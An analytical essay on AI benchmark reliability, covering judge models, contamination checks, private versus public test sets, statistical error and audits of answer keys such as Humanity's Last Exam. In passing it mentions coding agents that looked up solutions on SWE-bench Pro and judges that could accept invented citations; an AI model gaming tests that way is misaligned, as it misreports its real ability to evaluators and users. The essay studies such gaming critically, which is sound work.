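Judge models check the finished files against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public example that does not count towards the score, includes a task to draw up a market overview. To meet one criterion, the model must take a company's refined market share from the second part of a source and its rank from the first part. At the benchmark's launch in June, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Strong models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed nothing beyond the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

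The launch data also give some support to the idea that preparing for a long task teaches useful habits. The two models with the best presentation ratings looked at images of their own finished pages 21 and 12 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever looked. A developer could train a model to check its pages just to do well on AA-Briefcase, and the habit would still be useful in an office. But the judging could also reward worse habits. The judges cannot open sources, so Artificial Analysis tells them to accept a citation if it is specific and well formed. An invented citation could therefore pass unless the criterion itself states the right answer.

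FrontierCode was created because the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified check only whether a program works. The leads who run a software project also reject working code that is badly written or hard to maintain. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four leads from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and many that had passed the tests would not have been accepted.

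Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its benchmark around this kind of review. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 project leads wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria, including blockers, which are faults that would make the lead refuse the change. An agent that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise it gets a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability.

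Some of the checks address faults that undermined SWE-bench. If the agent chooses a different function name than the original fix used, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to match. The agent must also write its own tests, which the grader runs on the unfixed code to confirm that they fail. Before a task entered the benchmark, its author tried to pass it with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, and Devin looked for further loopholes.

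One task requires a program to send all its warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. This is sound engineering advice, but it makes the score depend partly on how strict each project's lead is, and a developer could study those preferences. In the June version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The version in the index has 132 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 led it at launch with 46%.

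Terminal-Bench-Science takes its tasks from scientists' own work. In one, listed in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, the agent uses satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In another, it proves a theorem in a language that a computer can check. Each task has its own automated tests, and the agent must pass all of them, with no judge model involved. Scientists proposed 920 tasks and reviewers approved 464, but Terminal-Bench kept only 70. The others were too easy for current models, too vague to grade or unfinished.

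### How much protection breadth gives

An index of nine tests limits how much a developer can gain by gaming any one of them. A 20-point gain on a test with a 10% weight raises the index by only 2 points. But 2 points would have been enough to change the leader when Version 5 launched, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. On a test with a 15% weight, an extra 7 points would close a one-point gap.

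The leaders differ by about this much on particular tests. Opus 5.5 scored 4 points higher than Astra on both FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, a revised set of expert questions, and together these results added 1 point to its lead on the index. Astra scored 4 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, which reduced Opus 5.5's lead by 0.6 points.

Averaging protects an index well when one test leaks by accident, but much less when a developer prepares for every test, because 5 unearned points on each test add 5 unearned points to the index. Preparing for nine tests takes more work than preparing for one, but the tests overlap. FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests make up 40% of the index, and all three require an agent to work through a command line, so practice for one should help with the others.

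Combining many tests also reduces the effect of luck by less than the number of tests suggests. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for version 4.0 of its index, after running certain models more than ten times. That interval doesn't include error from the choice of questions.

In version 5 this error is large, because half of the index comes from four tests with only 308 tasks in total. Applying the simple formula to FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt gives the leader's index a standard error of about 1.5 points, even if the other five tests were perfectly accurate. If two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them also has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A lead would then need to be roughly 3 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Repeated attempts lower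 this threshold somewhat, but Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra could still easily be luck, and its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is borderline.

### What happened to CritPt

Hard tests tend to be small because good hard questions are scarce and expensive. CritPt v2 has 70 problems. When it launched, seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of the index. Each of the remaining 40 is therefore worth 2.5 points.

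GPT-6 Astra led this hard subset with 72%. With 40 problems, the simple standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/40) = 0.071, or about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval from 58% to 86%. Each model attempts every problem five times, so the actual error is somewhere between 3.2 and 7 points, depending on how the model's chance of success varies across problems. If it always solves some problems and never solves the others, further attempts add nothing and the error stays at 7 points. The error would fall to 3.2 points if the model had the same 72% chance on every problem, because five rounds would then be as good as 200 separate problems.

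Opus 5.5 scored 61%, 11 points behind. The standard error of that gap is 10.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem, with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, lowers it to 7.4 points. Even then, the gap that looks decisive is only 1.5 standard errors.

Dropping the easy problems also hides real differences between models. Suppose model A solves all 30 of the dropped problems and 20 of the other 40, while model B solves 24 and 20:

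| | Dropped problems | Hard subset | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 30 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Model B | 24 of 30 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 44 of 70 (63%) |
| **Gap** | 6 problems | **0 points** | **about 9 points** |

A physicist who wanted a dependable assistant for routine calculations would prefer model A, but the hard subset gives no reason to choose it. Model B cannot be one of the seven models used to filter the problems, since all seven solved the 30 problems. The filter therefore mainly affects comparisons with smaller, cheaper or older models.

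The filter keeps every difference among the seven models themselves, but it adds no information about them. If one of them solves 25 of the 40 hard problems and another solves 20, the gap is 7 percentage points on the full test and 12.5 on the hard subset. The standard error of the gap grows by nearly the same factor, so the wider gap is no better evidence that one model is stronger. Because CritPt kept its 10% share of the index, the same five problems are now worth 1.25 index points, up from 0.7.

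### Running costs and model judges

A larger test would help with all of this, but long tasks are expensive to run. In January, a complete run of the index cost between $988 and $2,322 for four of the leading models, according to The Decoder. Five months later, running Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase alone cost more than $31 per task, or over $2,800 for all 91 tasks. That is more than the whole index had cost to run with GPT-5.2 in January.

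Artificial Analysis began publishing an average cost per task in June, when the highest figure was $3.25. When version 5 launched, the ten highest-scoring models averaged from $0.96 per task for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Prices and models also changed between the two dates, so harder tests explain only part of the increase. A full run of Terminal-Bench-Science with GPT-6 Astra cost $4,997. Halving the standard error would require four times as many tasks, which would cost about $20,000 for one model on one test. Few university groups could afford to check a leaderboard at these prices.

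The score also depends on how much a tester spends, because developers offer "effort" settings that control how much a model computes before it answers. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at $0.98 per task on the lowest setting and 58 at $10.04 on the highest. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 55 for $1.27. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis had already found two models that both scored 53 but cost $3.26 and $7.63. Few buyers would consider such models equal, but they tie in a ranking based only on score.

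Complex work is also hard to grade without another model. Five of the nine tests in version 5, with 60% of the weight, depend at least partly on judge models. The HLE-Diamond judge only checks whether an answer matches the key, but the AA-Briefcase judges must pick the better analysis from two reports, and they are older than the best models they grade. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for AA-Briefcase to limit any preference for models from a judge's own company. An OpenAI model is the only judge on the other four judged tests.

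The August update gives a rough idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests with a newer model that agreed well with human graders. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7. Artificial Analysis also introduced a new version of the banking test in the same update, so the new judges may not account for the whole rise. When models are closely ranked, the effect of changing judges can be larger than the gap between them.

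### How long difficulty lasts

When Terminal-Bench-Science came out in August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks, already above the target of 10–20%. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% on the leaderboard that Snorkel AI publishes. The stated margin of ±3.2 points is too narrow, because it is only one standard error and counts three attempts at each of 70 tasks as 210 independent results. With tasks as the unit, the standard error could be as high as 5.6 points, but no plausible margin would explain a rise of 38 points.

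Gaming is one possible cause. The tasks are public, and contributors developed them in the open before the release. But Astra came out on 3 September, which left its developer little time to train on the finished set.

The way reviewers chose the tasks probably explains some of the rise. They calibrated the tasks against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which favoured tasks that those two models failed. A new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would score higher than either. Humanity's Last Exam also filtered its questions against particular models, so Artificial Analysis discourages some comparisons on it. Astra's results are consistent with this effect, since it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 46 points on Terminal-Bench-Science but by only 19 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

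Much of the progress is nevertheless real. CritPt's top score rose from 11.6% in January to 72% in October, on what had been the harder part of the test. Its answers are secret, so a leak of public answers cannot explain the rise. The comparison is imperfect, because the later models could run code and some of the problems had been corrected. But models are improving fast enough that a hard test can become too easy within months, even if nobody cheats.

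Harder tests can also make cheating more rewarding, as Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic results suggested. A developer with a leaked answer key could add at most 3 points to a score of 97%, but up to 54 points to a score of 46%. To guard against cheating, FrontierCode keeps its tasks private and gives zero to any agent that looks up the solution, as some did on SWE-bench Pro.

Some maintainers want developers to train for their tests. The abstract of a June talk on Terminal-Bench-Science, published by the Harvard astrophysics group AstroAI, credits the original Terminal-Bench with speeding up progress on coding agents by "defining what leading labs measure and optimize for". On this view, developers are supposed to optimize for the test, so maintainers need to make it a good target. This is a reasonable defence of long, realistic tasks and the best reason to prefer them to exam questions.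 But it holds only if skill at the chosen tasks carries over to others, and 70 tasks are a small sample of science.

Harder tasks reduce the benefit of narrow preparation, but they only postpone saturation and do nothing to stop leaks. Terminal-Bench-Science plans to handle saturation by retiring tasks as agents master them and calibrating each release against the strongest models of the moment. The deadline for contributions to the second release was 5 October, about two months after the first.

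## The case for keeping test questions private

A developer cannot train a model to repeat the answer to a question the developer has never seen. This is the main argument for private tests, and it holds whether the developer would have cheated or picked up the questions from the web by accident.

A private test can also help check a public one, as GSM1k did for GSM8k. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a starker example from programming contests in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved all ten of the old problems it was given and none of the ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but luck alone would almost never produce that difference.

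Another argument for secrecy, from economics, is that it can discourage developers from putting all their effort into one test. Truong and colleagues review several theoretical models in which hiding part of a scoring rule reduces gaming. In one, published by Ederer and colleagues in 2018, whoever sets the reward announces two possible sets of weights and picks between them at random. Suppose the weights on coding and factual recall will be either 0.5 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.5, and a developer has time to gain ten points on one test or five on each. Working only on coding adds either 5 points or 2 to the index, while splitting the effort adds 3.5 for certain. The averages are the same, so a developer who dislikes risk will split. The result depends on particular assumptions, and openness can do better when the effort goes into real improvement. Hiding the weights would also go further than current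 practice, since Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and keeps only questions and answers secret.

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. One of their examples is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board, which runs the test, keeps the current questions confidential and publishes studies of how well the scores predict university grades. AI benchmark questions are harder to keep private, because a company whose model takes a test could record all of them, while a pupil remembers only a few.

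### What makes up the private 60%

When Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index in September 2026, it said that held-out material now made up 40% of the weight, double the figure for version 4.1 in June. The material consisted of AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt. AA-Briefcase was new to the index, so the other two presumably accounted for the 20% in June. Version 5 raised the share to 60% in October, which made it the first version to rest mostly on private data. The methodology page marks each test as private or not:

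| Test in version 5 | Weight | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Questions and answers |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Questions and answers |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Questions and answers |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Questions and answers |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Answers, and which 40 of the 70 problems count |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Nothing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Nothing |
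| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Nothing |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Nothing |

Tests with private questions make up 50% of the index, and CritPt, which mainly keeps its answers private, makes up another 10%. The protection varies by subject. Private tests account for 20 of the 25 points for knowledge work but only 10 of the 25 for science, all from CritPt.

The four public tests, which make up 40% of the index, can still decide first place. Three unearned points on each would add 1.2 points to the index, more than Claude Opus 5.5's lead at launch.

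A test can also count as private even if some of its questions are public. Until October, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis had published 600 of them as a sample. A model that would otherwise have answered half of the questions correctly could have gained 5 percentage points by memorising that sample. The new version has 3,000 questions, none of them from the published sample.

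### Secret answers to public questions

CritPt has released its revised physics problems but keeps the answers on its own grading server. Any physicist can read the problems and object to a bad one, but nobody can copy the answers from the web. Guessing is very unlikely to work because the answers are numbers, formulas and short programs.

A developer can still pay experts to solve the problems and then train a model on their solutions, so secret answers protect a test better when its questions are hard. A competent adult could rebuild the answer key to a school arithmetic test in a few days. CritPt drew on more than 60 researchers, so rebuilding its key would be expensive, but it has only 70 problems and the large developers have plenty of money. For the price of running a model, a developer could have collected answers to the 30 easy problems that the index leaves out. Artificial Analysis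 doesn't publish which 40 problems the index uses, but a developer could guess most of them from the ones its own models get wrong.

### How to read a gap between public and private scores

If the questions are secret, outsiders cannot see what the test is like, so Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience questions that do not count towards the score. It adjusted the sample so that models get similar results on the public and private questions, both in how often they answer correctly and in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining to answer. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on them.

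To see how this works, suppose a benchmark has 500 public and 500 private questions, and a new model gets 70% of the public ones right and 62% of the private ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.62 × 0.38/500) = 0.030

or 3 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points is unlikely to be luck. But the public questions may simply be easier. Older models can settle this if their developers finished training them before the public questions came out, because those models cannot have memorised them. Here are two possible results for the older models:

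| | Public score | Private score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Older models, if the sets are equally hard | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Older models, if the public set is easier | 66% | 60% | 6 points |

The part of the gap that may come from contamination is the new model's gap minus the older models' gap. If the sets are equally hard, that is the full 8 points. If the public set is easier, it is only 2 points, which could well be luck. A difference in difficulty can also hide contamination. If the public set were 8 points harder than the private one, a model that gained 8 points from memory would show no gap. The subtraction works best when the older models are about as strong as the new one, because a difference in difficulty affects scores less as they approach 100%.

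In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) made this check for a benchmark on Thai law. Their private test has 500 cases, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. They drew a public set of 498 cases in the same way, leaving out any that shared a legal question with a private case. They ran 13 open-weight models on both sets. On a scale from 0 to 10, each model's two scores differed by 0.05 on average and never by more than 0.16. A later model that scored half a point higher on the public cases than on the private ones would stand out.

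Even with a small gap, a NitiBench+ score could still partly reflect memorization. The cases and their answers come from real court decisions, which a model may have read in training. Having read them would raise both scores equally, so the gap would not change.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which a model has to work out unfamiliar rules for itself. Outside developers can ask the foundation to verify an open-source system's score, and it accepts the score only if the gap between the public and private results is small enough. The limit is 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the foundation matched the two sets to within about one point, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, where the public puzzles are harder. The 8-point gap from the example would therefore pass on ARC-AGI-1 and fail on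 ARC-AGI-2. It would also pass on ARC-AGI-3, even though the public score in the example is higher and the foundation expects it to be lower on that test, because the rule ignores which score is higher.

The 3-point limit looks too strict for the size of the test. A score of 50% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a system that hasn't been gamed could easily fall outside the limit by chance.

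### ARC Prize's levels of secrecy

Because commercial models usually run on other companies' computers, ARC Prize keeps two secret sets of puzzles for each version of its benchmark. Each of the two for ARC-AGI-2 contains 120 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set and accepts that some of it may leak over time. It reserves the fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, for its prize competition.

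The ARC Prize rules are meant to slow the leak. Developers must agree not to keep any data from the test, and the foundation turns off web search so that a model cannot spread the puzzles. Donors, who include AI developers, get no access to either secret set. The foundation normally tests a commercial model only if it comes from a service with revenue above $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. It can remove the results of a developer that breaks the rules and ban it from future tests. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so an old set matters less by the time it has been widely exposed.

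Strict rules can leave a model without a score. In June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required data retention, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

ARC Prize also watches how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over time. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private set has leaked. Suppose that the sets are equally hard and that models score 70% on the public puzzles and 62% on the semi-private ones. A year later, new models score 75% on both. Developers may have stopped training on the public puzzles, or they may have started to benefit from leaked semi-private ones. Testing the models on a third set that nobody has seen would help distinguish these explanations, since a score of 65% there would point to a leak. ARC Prize cannot use its fully private set for this with commercial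 models, because sending the puzzles out would end their secrecy.

### Reserves, alarms and first encounters

When a private set leaks, the maintainer needs another one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues kept 672 NitiBench+ cases in reserve to replace their 500 private ones if necessary. This is a good precaution, because writing and checking new questions takes time, and the leaderboard would be unreliable until they were finished. But drawing the main sets used up the smaller subjects. The whole benchmark has only 56 securities and finance cases, and at least 29 of them went into the private test. That leaves at most 27 for the public set and the reserve combined, so the reserve cannot replace the test without changing the mix of subjects.

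A reserve of questions is only useful if the maintainer notices that the test has leaked. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) build exams from published medical case reports. Every January and July, they replace the whole public set with cases from the preceding six months, which they estimate costs $53,500 each time, mostly for checks by physicians. Between replacements, they run a smaller private test every month on newly published cases. A model trained on the public set would score higher on it than on the monthly test, which would alert them to the leak.

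The first two monthly tests, from July and August 2025, had 140 items each. At that size, a score of 36% has a standard error of about 4 points, so one month's test can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Combining four months would lower that threshold to about 5 points. The tests are therefore good for catching blatant contamination but not for measuring a small advantage.

Wang and colleagues report that scores barely changed from month to month, which they take as confirmation that the safeguards work. The results are oddly uniform, with all nine models scoring 1.3 or 1.4 points above their main result in July and 1.2 to 1.4 points below it in August. With samples of 140 cases, these differences would normally vary much more between models, so the figures are weak evidence of how the alarm would perform in practice.

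Scale AI, the data company behind GSM1k, adopted a stricter rule for its SEAL leaderboards. It assumed that a developer may have seen the questions once one of its models had answered them. Under the policy in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model could by default enter only if its developer was encountering the questions for the first time. A company that entered a model in March could not enter its successor in September unless Scale AI had replaced the questions. This protects the leaderboards even if a developer records the questions and breaks a promise to delete them.

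The rule requires the maintainer to have new questions for almost every release by a major developer. It also prevents readers from comparing a company's old and new models on the same test. The 2024 policy allowed exceptions for major launches if Scale AI thought the risk was low, with the model greyed out and a warning beside its score. That is a reasonable compromise, although a developer gains most from a high score during a major launch. The rule appears without the exception on a later page, Scale AI's *SEAL LLM Leaderboards*, which by then included leaderboards with public questions, such as the public part of SWE-bench Pro. A first-encounter rule doesn't protect those questions, because a developer can read them without entering a model.

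### Practice and saturation

A developer who knows the format of a private test can write thousands of similar questions without seeing a real one. Sample questions released to help outsiders understand the test make this easier. Scale AI therefore overstated its case in 2024 when it advertised its leaderboards as using "private datasets that can't be gamed".

Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 5 specifically for the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. It developed the model after the puzzle format became public, and the model beat its rivals on them by a wide margin. On Witness, another private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible explanation, but nobody has shown that it took place, and the two benchmarks may test different skills.

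In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) try to discourage practice instead of keeping the test secret. They publish all 80 of their programming problems and test cases, but ask for solutions in languages that almost nobody uses, such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved every problem in Python but no more than 11.2% in any of the five obscure languages. Sharma and Chopra argue that training a model to write such languages makes no commercial sense. That is true as long as few people care about the score, but if a well-known index adopted the benchmark, developers would have a reason to train for it.

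Secrecy does not prevent saturation either, because a model that has learned the subject will answer private questions as easily as public ones. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October, it had to remove questions that had become too easy, even though it had kept nine-tenths of the original set private.

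## The case for public tests, and for tests published after use

When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed easy questions and reworded or corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It did not say how many questions were faulty or who had noticed them. While those questions were in use, a model could lose points for a right answer, and a customer comparing models could not have known.

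Public tests are useful because outsiders can rerun them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 63%, while Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed the same model at 68.1%. The difference may be due to chance or to different settings, but comparing the two figures shows readers that such scores are uncertain by several points. FrontierCode has the same weight in the index, but readers who doubt one of its scores cannot run the tasks to check it.

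Checking the answer key can greatly change how two models compare. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives the example of GSM8k, a public arithmetic test that researchers cleaned up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Both models were close to a perfect score, where most of the remaining "errors" were faults in the test.

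### What outsiders found in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a public test of 2,500 expert questions. The US nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, and offered $500,000 in prizes. Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe the solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable" in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

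In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, disputed this. It had tried its own agent on the chemistry and biology questions and found some of the official answers puzzling. It then used the agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in those subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

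One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out, and that the question was trivia. Anyone who reads the question can form an opinion on whether it is trivia, which an error rate doesn't measure.

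FutureHouse had an interest in the result, since a faulty answer key would excuse some of its agent's mistakes. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it published a smaller set of vetted questions, so others could check its judgement.

The organisers' selection method helps explain the errors. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer, so a question whose official answer was wrong would almost always pass. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and some 13,000 questions got through. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5% had wrong answers. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass, making up about 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch the wrong answers, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

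Private tests that maintainers filter in this way have the same problem. If three of CritPt's 70 answers were wrong, all three would be among the 40 problems that count towards the index, because no model could have been marked correct on them in every attempt. The error rate would rise from 4.3% to 7.5%, and outsiders couldn't check the answers because they are secret.

### How many of the answers are wrong

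Phan and colleagues replied to the audit in their paper. They had asked students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and the organisers, students and question writers discussed each objection until they agreed. After using the first sample to find and fix common faults, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. If that figure comes from the second sample alone, its margin of error is about 5 points. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one expert's dissent was enough.

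Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% therefore comes from the rule for counting disagreements. Phan and colleagues argue that a single reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the answer. This is a good reason to consult several reviewers and the question's author, though an author with prize money and a co-authorship at stake may be slow to admit a mistake.

Their other main defence is weaker. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, so reviewers cannot easily confirm the answers from the literature. Those answers may be right, but they are not "easily verifiable", and a model that follows the published evidence will be marked wrong.

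The organisers also offered the public rewards for reporting mistakes. They removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web, and Scale AI says some of the replacements came from a backup pool.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, whose Qwen models were on the leaderboard. It covered all 2,500 questions. Experts examined each question, and several AI models attempted it eight times to help flag suspicious answers. Where a question looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections. The audit passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which is not scored.

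The models' scores can be used to estimate how many questions got a new wording or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the whole test, excluding questions with images. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the test. The scores of four other models give the same figure. Some changes only repaired garbled notation, so fewer than 26% of the questions had a wrong answer corrected, but there may be more wrong answers among the uncertain questions.

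| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The corrections raised every score but did not change the models' order. Some gaps did change, and GPT-5.2 went from 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 5 points behind. Four of the other six models gained more than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the company does not seem to have corrected the test in its own favour.

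Alibaba's audit could itself use checking. Its text and table give different figures for several of the gains, such as 10.79 and 11.50 points for DeepSeek. Some of its corrections are also debatable. One question is about a way to speed up text generation, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The task is to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The old answer was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences in how the hardware does the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the old answer.

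Because Alibaba published its corrections, other people can argue with them. A large part of the argument for openness is that an open test does not need neutral auditors. FutureHouse, Scale AI and Alibaba all had something to gain, but each had to make its case to people with different interests who could read the same questions.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. It replaced the full exam in the Intelligence Index in October 2026, 15 months after FutureHouse's audit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, so Opus 5.5's four-point lead on the test comes entirely from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% and Astra 50%. Knowledge answers are probably harder to check than reasoning answers, because the reader has to track down an obscure fact instead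 of following a derivation. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for the new set. If 18% of the knowledge answers were still wrong, even a perfect model would score about 82% on that half.

Fifteen months is a long time in this field. Publishing a test also doesn't guarantee that anyone will audit it, and outsiders can take a long time to find its faults. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported how many of its tests were faulty.

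### Errors in private answer keys

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis corrected "errors and ambiguities in answer keys" for AA-LCR, its own test of reasoning over long documents. Its questions were public, so an outsider could have found the mistakes. Artificial Analysis also corrected AA-Omniscience, but most of that test was private, so the company was largely checking its own work. It deserves credit for announcing both sets of corrections.

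Apart from the maintainer and its contractors, only the developers whose models answer the private questions are likely to see them. A developer that kept records of the questions could report errors in the answer key, but it would have a reason to report only those that lowered its own model's score. Fixing only those would raise the model's score and leave in place any errors that helped it.

Outsiders also cannot work out how much the errors in AA-Omniscience mattered. Models scored 2 points lower on average after the October revision, with a median drop of 0.6, but Artificial Analysis had also removed easy questions and added new ones.

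The published sample offers some help. If an outsider checked all 600 sample questions from the older version and found 30 wrong answers in the key, the error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The private questions might have a similar rate, but Artificial Analysis matched the two sets by models' scores, and two sets can produce similar scores without having equally accurate answer keys. The outsider also wouldn't know which private questions to fix.

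### Who pays for the tests

A private test also requires trust in the maintainer's motives. The best-known dispute about this concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. That December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role.

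Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In 2025, it also withheld the solutions to 20 of the roughly 50 problems in a harder set.

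None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. Readers of the o3 announcement did not know that the test was secret from every developer except OpenAI, which had paid for it.

Holding back solutions is a sensible remedy, but too few are held back to detect a small unfair advantage. For a model that scores 25% on both the 50 held-back problems and the other 250, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) = 0.067, or 6.7 points. An unfair advantage would have to be about 13 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from chance.

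Several tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index come from firms that sell other products to AI developers or compete with them. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, and Scale AI both sell training data to developers. Together, FrontierCode, GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond make up 30% of the index. A data company that writes a popular test knows best what practice material for it should look like, and customers who want higher scores have a reason to buy that material.

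Ownership can also link a test's makers to a company whose models it measures. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who is a senior author on the Humanity's Last Exam paper. The paper declares no competing interests. But the exam's questions are public, so a reader who suspects they favour Meta's models can look for evidence.

FrontierCode offers no such check because its tasks are private. Artificial Analysis runs the tasks itself, three times each, with its own agent software, so Cognition is not grading its competitors' models. But Cognition still chose the tasks and decided what counts as good code.

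Artificial Analysis has financial interests of its own. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, told the *Latent Space* podcast in early 2026 that it earns money from business subscriptions and from private benchmarking for AI companies. They said that nobody can pay for a place on the public leaderboard, and that the company also runs tests through accounts that do not identify it, to stop developers from giving it a better model than ordinary customers get.

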